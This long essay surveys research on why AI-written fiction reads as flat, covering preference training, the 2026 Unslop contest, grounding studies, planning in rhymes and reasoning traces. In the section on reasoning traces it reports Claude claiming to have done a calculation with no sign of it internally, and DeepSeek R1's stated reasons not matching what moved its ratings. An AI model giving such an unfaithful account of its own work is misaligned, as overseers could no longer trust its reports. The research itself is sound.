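Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* describes excessively showy prose in stories by DeepSeek's R1 and by an experimental OpenAI model trained for fiction. The OpenAI model, for example, wrote of "emotions dyed and draped over sentences". The blogger Nostalgebraist calls such effects "eyeball kicks", after a phrase of Allen Ginsberg's. Preference training seems to push a model towards whatever scores well, which may be polite prose when raters are judging an assistant and flashy prose when the aim is to impress. The result in both cases is better described as sameness than blandness.

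### The Unslop contest

In spring 2026 the company Hyperstition ran a contest to find out how good a story a model could write without human editing. Rachel Horst, an educator and AI researcher whose entry reached the semifinals, describes the rules in *Machining Friction*. Applicants first had to explain what was wrong with AI fiction and how they would fix it. Two rounds of cuts removed well over a hundred of them. The organisers bought each of the rest a subscription to Claude, or to another model on request, and gave them until 30 April to produce a story of under 10,000 words. Entrants could shape the story only through the "harness", the system of prompts, source texts and automatic revisions around the model.

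The winner was "The June", about a man who can turn his experiences into food. It opens with him receiving a medal for a life spent preserving feeling, then going home to lie in the dark and eat the day's experiences.

Branwen, who discussed the results at length, thought the best entries were worth reading and might be worth rereading after careful editing. The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* quotes this verdict but is less favorable, calling the stories not slop but not especially good either, like much human fiction. Others were harsher. On The Motte, a discussion forum, a reader complained of needless metaphors and quoted a passage that uses three images in a row to say that something tasted of nothing. A commenter in a Hacker News thread, *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, compared the entries with new stories in Clarkesworld and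 Granta and found the contest prose full of clichés.

All these readers knew that a model had written the stories, and labeling a story as model-written is enough to lower its ratings. But their complaints are specific and match those of the writers who edited model paragraphs in 2024.

On rereading the stories, Branwen also noticed that many could pass for allegories about chatbots, usually about their powerlessness and need for more freedom. In "The Tallyman", a supernatural debt collector with a clerk's voice seems to regret what the rules require but can't take an ounce less than the debt. Most of the judges had missed the pattern. Some Hacker News readers agreed that the Tallyman resembled an AI but could find no moral about freedom, and one thought the obsession was the reader's. Allegories are easy to find when you look for them, and nobody has tried the same reading on a matching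 set of human stories. If Branwen is right, though, a good harness can vary the genre, setting and style while the same theme keeps recurring.

The contest is a weaker test of Branwen's original argument than it first appears, because the organisers supplied assistants that had already been through post-training. The results show how far clever prompting can get around the effects of that training, and a base model might do better or worse. One finalist said the biggest improvement came from giving the model a large body of the finalist's own writing. Branwen had come to rely on similar methods by 2025, according to *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025). One is to have a model suggest edits to a good text, which tend to push it towards the chatbot style, and then use those edits as examples of what to avoid.

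### Whether next-word prediction is enough to explain it

Some people think language models would write bland prose even without post-training, because a program that predicts the next word must prefer the expected word, and expected words make dull prose. The flash-fiction editor's opinion that DeepSeek's story took the obvious option at every level fits this explanation. Horst gives the example of an OpenAI model's 2025 story whose narrator says "I am nothing if not a democracy of ghosts". Horst asked ChatGPT for alternatives and got "a chorus of echoes", "a republic of voices" and nine others, any of which would have fitted equally well. Horst concludes that everything in such a story is replaceable.

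The argument confuses predicting a word with always choosing the likeliest one. Suppose that after a certain phrase, human writers use a stock word nine times in ten and a fresh one the tenth time. Pretraining charges the model −log(p) for each word, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. A model that gives the stock word 90% and the fresh one 10% pays on average

−(0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1) ≈ 0.33.

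A model that exaggerates, with 99% and 1%, pays

−(0.9 × log 0.99 + 0.1 × log 0.01) ≈ 0.47.

A model gets the lowest pretraining loss by matching its sources, so writing more conventionally than they do raises the loss. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) contrasts pretraining, which teaches a model the spread of its data, with maximising a reward, which collapses that spread.

The claim is partly right. Sampling settings can bring back the bias toward conventional words, since at a temperature of 0.5 the model in this example would use the stock word 99% of the time. A model also matches everything it was trained on, most of which isn't good fiction, and a short request does little to steer it toward any particular author's style. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, even the base model, which had no post-training, moved between topics about 8% more evenly than the human writers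 did. But the gap for the final model was 22%, and the base model's style was far more varied than the human writers', so prediction alone can't account for the sameness.

Fine-tuning is the best evidence against the strong version of the claim. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon trained copies of GPT-4o, each on one author's works. The copies still wrote one token at a time, yet expert readers narrowly preferred their excerpts to those of trained writers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that this kind of training does not inherently make outputs more alike. Depending on the model and the data, it can leave outputs too alike or too varied, and it can correct either fault. In a smaller example from *CreativeInstruct* (2026), an ordinary Llama assistant, asked for a story about the only person who remembers yesterday, kept opening with lines like "I woke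 up to an eerie silence". After further training on varied stories, its stories varied in framing and structure.

It is harder to say whether fine-tuning uncovers an ability or adds one. Sample excerpts in the prompt weren't enough to please the experts, so something in the model had to change. But the fine-tuning was tiny compared with the original training, and it can hardly have taught GPT-4o to write good English sentences. Most of the skill was presumably there already, as Branwen supposed. The author's books may have supplied the rest, including the choice of what is worth noticing. Imitating a known writer also can't show whether the model has a good style of its own.

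Lambert gives a commercial explanation for why assistants still write as they do if a modest amount of training helps this much. GPT-4.5, which had only light post-training, wrote slightly better prose, but OpenAI withdrew it soon after launch because it was slow and expensive. The money is in coding and office work, where a distinctive voice gets in the way, and no developer will give up performance there for better fiction. *Will A.I. writing ever be good?* adds that nobody has yet seriously tried to build a model that is great at writing. Lambert expects someone to pay for one eventually, but doubts that it would match the best human writers within a few years.

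## Whether models lack a world to write from

Many model stories may sound alike because of post-training, but they may also sound alike because a model has nothing of its own to write about. A novelist who sets a scene in a kitchen has stood in kitchens, can picture this one while writing, and grew up in a particular household. A model has only text and, more recently, images to draw on. Researchers use the word "grounding" for the link, through perception, action or experience, between a word and what it refers to. Many critics think model prose lacks it.

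The complaint combines three claims, which predict different faults.

- A model has no body, so it has never felt heat or lifted anything. Its sensory detail should be scarce, or slightly wrong.
- A model has no reliable world model, meaning an internal representation of how things are arranged and how they change. People and objects in its stories should turn up where they can't be.
- A model has no life and no place in a society. Its stories should be set nowhere in particular and take no real view of the people in them.

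A story can have one of these faults without the others. For example, a detective story might keep track of which doors are locked but still read as if its author had no firsthand knowledge of the police.

### Mood and movement

In *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds*, Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues (2026) measured how stories present their settings. They drew 1,000 works of English fiction from 1800 to 1920 and 1,000 of German fiction from 1780 to 1940. They gave the first sentence and genre of each to GPT 4.1, Llama 3.3, Mistral 3.2 and Gemma 3, and had each model write four chapters. A program trained on hand-labelled fiction then sorted every sentence in the human and model texts into one of five categories.

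Two of the categories matter most here. In action space, characters move through a place and use the things in it, as when a man jumps up, jerks the window-shade and drags his chair closer to examine some shoes. In perceived space, the place affects a character through mood and the senses, as in "The terror of loneliness among those overhanging mountains gripped at the boy's throat". The other categories cover views of a place from a fixed spot, neutral description, and sentences with no setting.

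In the first 15 sentences of the English stories, perceived space made up about 47% of GPT 4.1's sentences and 19% of the human writers'. The other three models also had higher shares than the human writers.

One of the shared opening sentences comes from Frank Norris's 1899 novel *McTeague*, in which a San Francisco dentist goes out for Sunday dinner. Norris has him eat, buy a pitcher of beer on the way back, take off his coat and shoes, fill the stove and fall asleep in his operating chair. GPT 4.1 has him stay at the table, turning a fork over under a "sullen, unpolished grey" sky, and describes the worn wood and the smell of old oilcloth. A reader learns from Norris's paragraph how the dentist spends his Sundays, but learns little about him from GPT 4.1's, which mainly suggests that it will rain.

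The pattern is less consistent over whole stories. Rohrbacher and colleagues conclude that models write with less action than people do, and in English that holds for Llama, Gemma and Mistral. But GPT 4.1, which wrote the most atmosphere, wrote about as much action as the human authors. Its extra atmosphere took the place of sentences with no setting, such as plain dialogue.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The human fiction in English is at least a century old, and the models didn't know when each opening was written. The researchers found no steady trend within the period, but we can't infer from that how novelists write now. Every version of the prompt also asked the model to write as an award-winning author, which may have encouraged ornate prose.

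Sentence length is another problem, because each sentence got only one label and the human sentences averaged 25 words in English, while GPT 4.1's averaged 16. Norris's long sentence about the coat, the stove and the beer ends with McTeague "crop-full, stupid, and warm", but all of it counts as action. If a model put the warmth in a separate sentence, that sentence would count as perceived space. The program seems sound. Its labels matched human labels 78% of the time, about as often as two people's labels matched each other, and it rarely confused mood with action. These problems probably account for some of the English gap, but the gap is large enough that some of it would likely remain without them.

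The German stories are more informative about the cause. GPT 4.1 again used much more perceived space than the human authors, but in several later parts of the stories, Gemma and Mistral used about as much as the humans, and Llama used less. Models have no body in either language, so the lack of one can't explain an excess that varies with the language. Rohrbacher and colleagues suspect post-training, in which raters may reward emotionally resonant prose. If most of those raters were judging English text, the excess might well be smaller in German.

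### Sensory words without senses

UCLA Health quotes Akila Kadambi, a psychiatry researcher there, who argues that AI systems lack the body that tells a person when they are uncertain or depleted. Kadambi adds that the systems "can sound experiential, whether they should be or not". That is a safety concern, but it also considerably weakens the case that lacking a body makes their fiction worse, because a story only has to sound as if someone had lived it.

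*The Zero Body Problem* (Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno, 2025) compared the sensory language in human stories written for 1,000 Reddit prompts with that in stories by 19 models. It scored the stories using thousands of people's ratings of how strongly they experience a word through each sense or part of the body. Every model differed from the human writers on at least ten of twelve measures. Gemini models used more sensory language than people on most measures, while the Llama, OLMo, Phi and Qwen models mostly used less.

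In one prompt, God appears to everyone in disguise and the narrator is the only person who has noticed. Gemini 2.0 Flash opened with a chipped mug warming the narrator's hands and rain on the window. Phi 4's narrator claimed "an uncanny knack for noticing the peculiarities in everyday life" but didn't mention any.

None of the 19 models has a body, so lacking one can't explain why they differ from one another. Training may be part of the reason. In a set of preference data from Anthropic, the answers that raters rejected had more visual, tactile and concrete language than the ones they chose. But these gaps were small, and the answers were assistant replies rather than stories.

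A model could also use the usual amount of sensory language and get the senses wrong. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models rate about 4,400 words on questions people had already answered, such as how exciting a flower is, how much one experiences it by smell, and how much through movements of the torso. The models' ratings were closest to people's on questions that didn't involve the senses or movement, and furthest on movement. GPT-4 agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another on all seven scales that involved neither, four of the six sensory scales and two of the five movement scales.

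That fits the idea that having a body matters. But it may not explain the shortage of action in the writing of three of Rohrbacher and colleagues' models, because rating the word "swing" is a different skill from describing someone on a swing, and these models are now old.

There are good replies to the claim about senses. Writers often describe what they haven't experienced. Stephen Crane wrote *The Red Badge of Courage*, a novel about a frightened soldier, before he had seen a battle. Crane had a body and had been frightened, though, so his example shows only that writers can describe places they haven't been. Xu and colleagues mention a closer parallel in people born with little or no sight, whose concepts of colour are similar to those of sighted people. These people must have learned much of this from language.

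*Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) offers more direct evidence. Researchers told models trained only on text to "see" what they were describing. In one example, the instruction led a model to describe the fried rice, omelette and sauce on the plate instead of the geography and culture around the dish. It also made the model's internal representation of the text more like an image model's representation of a picture. The model evidently had the visual detail but didn't use it until prompted.

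Many newer models also train on images. In Xu and colleagues' study, such models came closer to people on visual questions. Hicke and colleagues found that GPT-4o, which takes images, was closer to human writers than GPT-3.5 was on most of their measures. But training on images doesn't seem to remove the excess of mood. In Rohrbacher and colleagues' study, the two models with the largest excesses in English were GPT 4.1, which takes images, and Llama 3.3, which does not.

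### Who is standing where

People who write fiction with models often complain that the models are bad at blocking, the theatre term for where each person stands and moves. Early models would have a character take off the same pair of trousers twice in three sentences. Some users think the problem has gone. One cited a GPT-5.2 scene of a couple undressing and called its choreography accurate. In the scene, the man hangs his coat over a chair, and the woman tosses his tie onto a desk and folds her blouse on the chair. A few lines later, the coat, tie and blouse are all in a trail on the floor.

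Cudlenco, Masala and Leordeanu (2026) ran the strictest test of physical consistency in *Authoring for Living Worlds*. They had GPT-5 plan 50 stories in enough detail for characters in the video game *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* to act them out. The stories made sense as stories, but none would run in the game. Of the 45 plans GPT-5 completed, 21 had a character sit down again without having stood up, and five had a character put down an object they had never picked up.

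The researchers then gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, a program that tracked everyone's posture, possessions and seat, and rejected impossible moves. With the program's help, 20 of 25 stories ran, and the other five failed because the game crashed or stalled. The second test was easier in one respect, since its stories came from scenes the game had already played.

A game is also much stricter than a reader. If a woman sits by the window in one paragraph and at the piano in the next, readers assume that she got up. Other plans failed because GPT-5 got the name of an action slightly wrong or wanted a laptop in a living room where the game has none. So the score of 0 in 50 is weak evidence of how the stories would read. The improvement with the tracking program is more informative because it suggests that GPT-5 mainly had trouble keeping records over a long sequence.

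Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, tested models as narrators of interactive stories based on films. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, played a character who kept trying to break the plot, and it also checked each reply against a list of established facts. In one failure, a character who was on a bridge is suddenly standing in a doorway. The best narrator, GPT-5.2, got through 20 turns without any contradiction or broken plot rule in 42% of its stories. If the risk were the same on every turn, it would be

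1 − 0.42^(1/20) ≈ 4%

per turn, which is low for a single reply but adds up quickly. The difficult player was only part of the problem. With a cooperative one, GPT-4o-mini's stories lasted about twice as long, but 56% still ended in a contradiction of an established fact, compared with 60% before.

Ordinary stories are harder to check for contradictions, because different judges find different numbers of them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and had OpenAI's o4-mini list the contradictions. The judge found 0.11 per 10,000 words for GPT-5 and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, adapted the same benchmark and found 5.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna, a later model. Luna is unlikely to contradict itself almost fifty times as often as GPT-5, so these counts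 must depend heavily on the judge and its instructions.

Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies. Wan and Chen had models keep a record of each character's location, possessions and knowledge, and update it after every chapter. In stories of about 10,000 words, this cut the number of contradictions from 6.2 to 4.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the number fell only from 5.4 to 4.9, and an ordinary running summary did slightly better, at 4.6. Many contradictions remained even with the record, and forgetting where characters are can't explain them all.

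Models are good at following a scene that someone else has written. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote short narratives in which characters carry objects from place to place, and asked where one object ended up. People were right 75% to 79% of the time, depending on the form of the question. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, both trained only on text, were almost always right. The people had 40 seconds to read each narrative, whereas a novelist can reread a chapter. Still, a model that couldn't form any picture of a scene would fail this test. It seems more likely that models can follow a scene but don't reliably check it when writing a long one.

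Readers may not notice most of the slips. Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories and paid two professional web novelists a dollar a story to find them. The novelists found 171, and the automatic checker found 550. At that pay, and finishing in two days, the novelists must have read fast, but most people who read for pleasure aren't looking for errors. So contradictions are a poor explanation for why critics find a one-page story flat, though they could matter more in a long mystery, where readers keep track of who was in which room.

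### A life and a position

The claim that models have no life to write from is the hardest to test, because it concerns what a story is about and what it takes for granted. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) examines stories that gpt-4o-mini wrote for many countries. In the typical American story, a woman leaves a stressful city job for her small hometown. In stories for other countries, too, the protagonist usually lives in a small town or village and revives the community by organising a heritage festival. The stories do include local details, such as fjords in the Norwegian ones and olive trees in both the Israeli and Palestinian ones.

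This is what one would expect from a writer who had read about every country and lived in none, but it doesn't show that a model's lack of a life is the cause. The paper also compares the stories to Hallmark films, which are notoriously alike even though the people who make them have lived in particular places. Writers with lives to draw on can also produce placeless stories if they follow a formula.

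Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, try to measure this lack directly. They had GPT-5-mini score 100 short stories from 1 to 5 on three qualities. Fifty were canonical, by authors such as Chekhov, Kafka and Woolf. Thirty came from the "pulps" of 1880 to 1950, cheap commercial magazines of detective, horror and adventure stories. Mistral, Gemma and Llama models wrote the other twenty.

| Stories | Engagement with culture and power | Emotional depth | Philosophical depth | Average |
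|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 3.96 | 4.15 | 3.95 | 4.02 |
| Pulp magazines | 3.83 | 4.04 | 3.68 | 3.85 |
| Models | 2.55 | 3.36 | 2.59 | 2.83 |

The model stories scored below the pulps on every measure. They were 0.79 points behind the canonical stories on emotion, but 1.41 behind on culture and 1.36 on philosophy. Wang and Zhou think a model can learn emotional patterns from text but lacks the stance that the other two qualities require.

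There are several reasons to doubt this. A model did the scoring, and it may have recognised many of the famous stories. The differences between the canonical and pulp stories were small enough to be chance on all three qualities. Wang and Zhou also had the model score each story from the title and author alone, and each group's averages moved by no more than 0.09. Nobody can judge the philosophical depth of an unknown model's story from its title, so the matching scores suggest that something other than the text was setting them, though Wang and Zhou take them as a sign that the method is robust.

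The model stories were also a weak basis for comparison. They came from a 2024 collection, and Wang and Zhou chose ten of the twenty for their average or low quality. Claude Sonnet ranked a sample of the 100 stories much as GPT-5-mini did, but its training would have included the same classics. The gap between model stories and pulps may be real, but the study is weak evidence for it and weaker evidence about its cause.

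Fine-tuning is some evidence against the claim. Expert readers narrowly preferred the fine-tuned GPT-4o's excerpts to those of trained writers, although the model had no life or social position. But the authors it imitated had lives, and the prompts supplied the events. A defender of the claim could fairly reply that the model was borrowing a position, and that it would have had nothing to borrow if nobody had written the books.

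### Telling the explanations apart

Running Rohrbacher and colleagues' program on a base model and on the same model after post-training could show whether post-training causes the excess of mood. If only the later version overdoes mood, post-training is the cause, and if the base model does it too, the cause lies in the training text or in how models learn from it. Comparing the models' prose with novels from the past few years, while accounting for sentence length, would show how much of the gap is a difference between centuries. To test the role of the senses, researchers could train two copies of one model, one on text alone and the other on text, images and video, and compare how they describe a person climbing stairs or lifting a heavy box.

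Testing the claim that models write worse because they have no life to draw on requires a comparison with human outsiders. Suppose that people from a town, novelists who have only read about it, and a model all write stories set there, and residents judge the stories without knowing who wrote them. If the residents find the outsiders' stories as false as the model's, the trouble is ignorance of the town, which more reading might fix. If they accept the outsiders' stories but not the model's, the claim would look much stronger. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) provides a method that could help. It looks for phrases that recur across stories for different cultures and so reveal a shared template.

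It is unclear whether any of this affects how much people enjoy a story, and the existing evidence offers critics little support. Sears and Weisberg's readers found ChatGPT's stories more absorbing than the human ones, so general readers may like atmosphere. Rohrbacher and colleagues suggest varying the kind of space in a story and measuring how readers respond. For example, a writer could take the GPT 4.1 version of McTeague's dinner, cut half the description of the weather and have him use the fork.

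## Whether models think differently from human writers as they write

A model could have plenty to write about and still write badly because of how it composes. People often find out what they think by writing it down. They reread their sentences, cut the ones they dislike, and keep in mind what a reader knows so far and hopes to learn next. On this view, a model only extends a text and is never bored or surprised by what it has written.

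### Writing as a way of finding out

*Why AI Will Never Write Good Literature*, a Substack essay by haleymoller, starts from a remark by the poet W. H. Auden. Auden saw no hope for a young poet who had something important to say, but some for one who liked to "hang around words" and listen to them. The essayist takes this to mean that writers often don't know their meaning in advance, so they try a phrase and drop it if it rings false. Training rewards a model for continuing, and the model gets no signal that a phrase is too grand or that it has nothing honest to say yet. Fairbanks similarly argued that, in essays, getting stuck is a sign that the writer's idea is wrong.

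In a study published in 1980, Linda Flower and John Hayes had experienced and novice writers think aloud while working on an article for a teenage magazine. The experienced writers developed detailed aims for how they wanted to affect those readers, while the novices thought more about conventions, such as the number of pages. Flower and Hayes later argued that writers sometimes change their main goals because of what they learn while writing. *Creative Quality Alignment* (Zou and Xu, 2026) cites a related claim by the linguists William Grabe and Robert Kaplan that a successful text has to satisfy the writer's intention, the audience's expectations and the facts of a shared world all at once.

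The claim that training only rewards continuing the text is fairly accurate for pretraining but not for post-training, where a reward model scores the finished answer, so a model can learn that raters dislike a grand phrase. But the model learns this during training, from other people's reactions, whereas a human writer reacts to their own sentence while they can still change it.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

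Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead, at least when it writes rhymes. This contradicts a simpler version of the argument, which says that a program that produces one word at a time can't plan ahead. Researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, but found that it had planned the rhyme before then.

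Researchers found activity representing "rabbit" inside a language model before it had written any of the second line of a rhyming couplet. When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added activity representing "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed. So the planned word affected the rest of the line as well as its ending.

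Anthropic says that even on short prompts its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of what it shows may be a product of the tools. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that the Anthropic team found planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. In a sample of 25 poems, adding a planned word made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

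Evidence from other models is mixed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) splits planning into two parts. In forward planning, something inside the model causes it to produce a particular later word. In backward planning, the same thing also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits. For example, the model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a" in "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant". Among five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), only the largest got this right consistently.

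Hanna and Ameisen then gave the models the opening lines of 985 couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When they pushed the larger models towards a different rhyme, the models switched to it in up to about 40% of cases, which counts as forward planning. But the words leading up to the new rhyme fitted it no better than the original words did. The models mostly wrote the second line with little planning and retrieved the rhyming sound near the end of the line.

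Whether a model plans its rhymes seems to depend on its size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that information about the coming rhyme appears at the line break as Qwen, Gemma and Llama models get larger. But information can be present without the model using it. Jacopin tested four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters by inserting a word's activity at the line break. The word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme didn't change. Jacopin thinks this result limits where Anthropic's finding applies but doesn't refute it. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports planning for rhymes in models as small as one billion parameters, so whether small models plan is still in dispute.

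Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning might be rare because, in pretraining, a model predicts each word of a text that somebody has already written. If it would have picked a word that is hard to continue from, it never has to continue from that word, because its next prediction follows the word the human writer chose. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue its own text, so it may create more pressure to plan.

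These results are good evidence against the claim that models can't look ahead, though a rhyme is one word, less than a line away, and a novelist may plan a revelation two hundred pages ahead. They provide little evidence about writing as discovery. In the rhyme experiment, the model settles on an ending and writes towards it. A writer who discovers meaning while writing does nearly the reverse, changing the ending after seeing where the sentences have gone.

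### Drafts that count words

A reasoning model writes a long series of notes, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. It can draft a sentence there and reject it, so the criticism that models never revise is no longer true of all of them.

*Steering Readerly Dynamics*, by Li and colleagues, includes some of these traces. In one, Qwen3.5-27B was continuing a fable in which a holy man's prayers bring back a wedding party that drowned twenty years earlier. The prompt asked for about 42 words, and the first draft had 36. To lengthen it, the model changed "The old woman clasps her daughter, weeping with joy rather than sorrow" to "clasps her daughter tight, weeping with joy rather than sorrow now". The added words don't improve the sentence for a reader. In much of the rest of the trace, the model also counted words or checked the format.

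In a second trace, from a prompt that asked for suspense to rise and fall, the model did consider the reader. It had the bride search for her husband, so that nobody would know whether he had come back too, and then it returned to counting. The model was closer here to Flower and Hayes's novices than to their experienced writers. But the researchers had asked for a set length and a strict format, so the model had good reason to check both.

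Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off comes closest to testing the writing process alone, because the training stays the same. Li and colleagues had another model score each passage from 0 to 100 for humor or suspense, then measured how far the continuations' scores were from those of the human originals. For comedy, reasoning cut Qwen's average error from 9.0 to 7.6 but used about 51 times as many tokens, while GPT-5.5's error went from 14.9 to 15.1. For suspense, reasoning made almost no difference to either model's error. Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether they preferred the continuations written with reasoning.

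A trace also isn't a reliable record of how a model reached its answer. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude claimed to have done a hard calculation, but the researchers found no sign of it inside the model.

### Telling good prose from damaged prose

Even if reasoning traces are unreliable, they might show whether a model can tell good writing from bad. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, had DeepSeek R1 rate 30 passages in six tiers, from novels by Toni Morrison and Virginia Woolf down to anonymous forum posts. The model put 24 of them in the right tier. In its traces, it gave more credit for deliberate choices than for correctness, and it scored competent news reports about 6 out of 10 and literary fiction 9 or 10.

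Moëll then damaged five famous passages in several ways, to see which changes lowered the score.

| Change | Average points lost |
|---|---|
| Plainer words, such as "mean" for "spiteful" | 0.4 |
| No imagery | 0.6 |
| Sentences of uniform length | 2.0 |
| A neutral voice | 2.3 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.8 |
| All of these together | 5.6 |

R1 often praised precise vocabulary in its reasoning traces, but plainer words hardly changed its scores, so its stated reasons were not a good guide to what moved its ratings. The ratings from Qwen's QwQ, another reasoning model, also changed least in response to vocabulary. These results don't show that words matter less than structure, because swapping a few words is a much smaller change than rewriting every sentence.

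Fame may have raised the scores. R1 named the author or the work in six of its 30 traces, all for passages in the top two tiers. The four literary passages it recognised averaged 9.5, while the one it didn't, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, got 8. To test this, Moëll wrote five new passages in the styles of the same novelists, with invented characters and settings. Over five runs the originals averaged 9.3 and the imitations 7.8. But the imitations were probably worse, as Moëll admits, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reputation from that of quality. New work by accomplished but little-known authors would make a better test.

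The experiment also had no human judges, and most of the distinctions were easy. For example, the fully damaged version of the opening of Morrison's *Beloved* begins "The house was bad. It had bad feelings." A model that prefers the original has some ability to judge prose, but a writer choosing between two decent drafts needs to make much finer distinctions. LLM judges also have other known biases.

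### Steering a story by the reader's reactions

Li and colleagues tried to use a separate model to give the writing model a sense of the reader. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on human stories and comedy routines to predict, from the text so far, how suspenseful or funny the next passage should be. GPT-5.5 or an ordinary Qwen model then wrote six versions of that passage, aiming for the predicted level. GPT-5.4-mini stood in for a reader and scored the versions, and the system kept the one closest to the prediction before going on to the next passage.

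In one variation, the system tracked the questions a reader would be asking. In one scene, a girl on a crowded bus offers her seat to a woman with a baby. In the human story, the woman protests that she is getting off in two stops, so we still don't know whether she will sit. In the guided version, she hesitates as the bus lurches. In the version GPT-5.5 wrote on its own, she sits at once, and the narrator watches "my coveted seat become a small lesson". This fits the hypothesis that assistants resolve things too early.

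Guidance brought the scores 12% to 35% closer to those of the human stories, or between one and five points on the 100-point scale. Gains this small are hard to interpret, because score differences of less than 10 points were a poor guide to how people's reactions differed. When GPT-5.4-mini scored two continuations more than 20 points apart, a majority of five people agreed with it about which was closer to the human one in 82% of suspense comparisons and 72% of humour ones.

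The direct human evidence covers only eight stories in each genre. In human ratings, guided stories moved closer to the human pattern for humour and further from it for suspense, but both differences could be due to chance. Following the human pattern may not make a text more enjoyable, and nothing here shows that readers preferred the guided text. Raters gave GPT-5.5's unguided comedy 3.46 out of 5 for engagement, the guided version 3.38 and the human comedians 2.75. However, a transcript of stand-up loses the performance, and eight routines is a small sample.

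When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to predict the next suspense score itself, its average error was 7.1. That was worse than the 4.8 of a program that ignored the story and added a random change taken from other stories. The fine-tuned model's average error was 2.5. The comparison may be unfair to GPT-5.5, because only the closest of each method's several guesses counted, which rewards varied guesses, and because another model produced the score they had to guess.

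### Teaching judgement with a hundred examples

Zou and Xu tried to teach a model literary judgement directly. They recorded conversations in which a questioner pressed an expert to explain decisions in fiction, such as why one line of dialogue works better than another. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a small base model, on about 100 of these explanations, which took under six minutes.

They tested it on 20 pairs of options for a point in a story, one good and one bad, and on 20 pairs about facts. Their measure of how far the context Y determines a choice X is

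I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) is the model's uncertainty about the choice without the context, and H(X|Y) is what remains once it has the context. They took the good option's score minus the bad one's. Training raised this difference from 14.4 to 23.9 on the literary pairs and made no clear difference on the factual ones.

The evidence for the gain is weaker than it looks. The paper evaluated the model at seven stages of training and chose the stage with the clearest result. At that stage, a gain this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. At five of the other six stages, the gain was not statistically significant.

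Zou and Xu didn't have the model write anything. They argue that they didn't need to, because a model draws words from the same probabilities it uses to judge how probable a passage is. They say reading and writing are therefore one ability in a model, whereas a person can read well and write poorly.

This doesn't follow, because a model can become more likely to write good phrases than bad ones and still rarely write good ones. Suppose that at some point in a story the model gives a good phrase a probability of 0.1%, a bad one 0.1%, and a stock phrase 60%. If training raises the good phrase to 0.4% and leaves the other two unchanged, the good phrase becomes four times as likely as the bad one, but the stock phrase is still 150 times as likely as the good one. Zou and Xu's second test is also evidence against their conclusion. After training, the model gave real passages from published fiction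 a lower probability than before, and the drop was slightly larger than for factual prose. They attribute this to a general narrowing of the model's output.

### Knowing what readers enjoy and producing it

The evidence gives more reason to doubt that models can write good prose than that they can recognise it. When Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu had models edit their own paragraphs, the models identified weak phrases adequately but wrote worse replacements than human writers did. R1 gave lower ratings to damaged versions of classics, and GPT-5.4-mini could roughly predict how people would react to a passage that was already written.

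Recognition seems less reliable for larger decisions. Rashkin and colleagues found that models often missed the biggest problem in a story, and GPT-5.5 did badly at predicting what should come next for the reader. But it followed a target fairly well when another model supplied one, so it may have more trouble choosing an effect than producing it.

Judgement can also make up for weak writing if a model writes several versions and the best is kept. Choosing the closest of six versions, with no other guidance, cut GPT-5.5's error on comedy from 14.9 to 11.5. Human writers do something similar when they discard drafts.

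### Separating process from training

None of this shows that the way models compose causes a gap in quality. Li and colleagues improved their stories partly by training a model on human ones, so a lack of suitable training would explain the original weakness equally well. Expert readers also narrowly preferred the fine-tuned GPT-4o's writing to that of trained writers, although it composed in the same way as the prompted version, without rethinking what it had written. This is evidence against process as the main cause. But the prompts supplied the events, so the original author had already done any discovery involved in working out the story. The result therefore doesn't show whether process matters when a story begins with only an idea.

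A direct test could have trained writers write some stories straight through, without deleting or going back, and others in their usual way. A model could write some stories in a single pass and others with unlimited drafts. Neither would get an outline, and readers would compare the stories blind. If process matters, the writers' straight-through stories should show some of the faults critics find in models' prose, and the writers' lead over the model should shrink when neither can revise. If the lead stays the same, the cause is more likely to be training or the material each can draw on. Repeating the test with a base model and its post-trained version would help separate those two explanations.

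The claim about discovery needs a further check. Every writer, including the model, could write down at the start what the story will be about, and judges could later compare that note with the finished story. If Auden's advice is right, the stories readers like best should often be ones that differ from their notes.

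## How to measure whether readers enjoy a text

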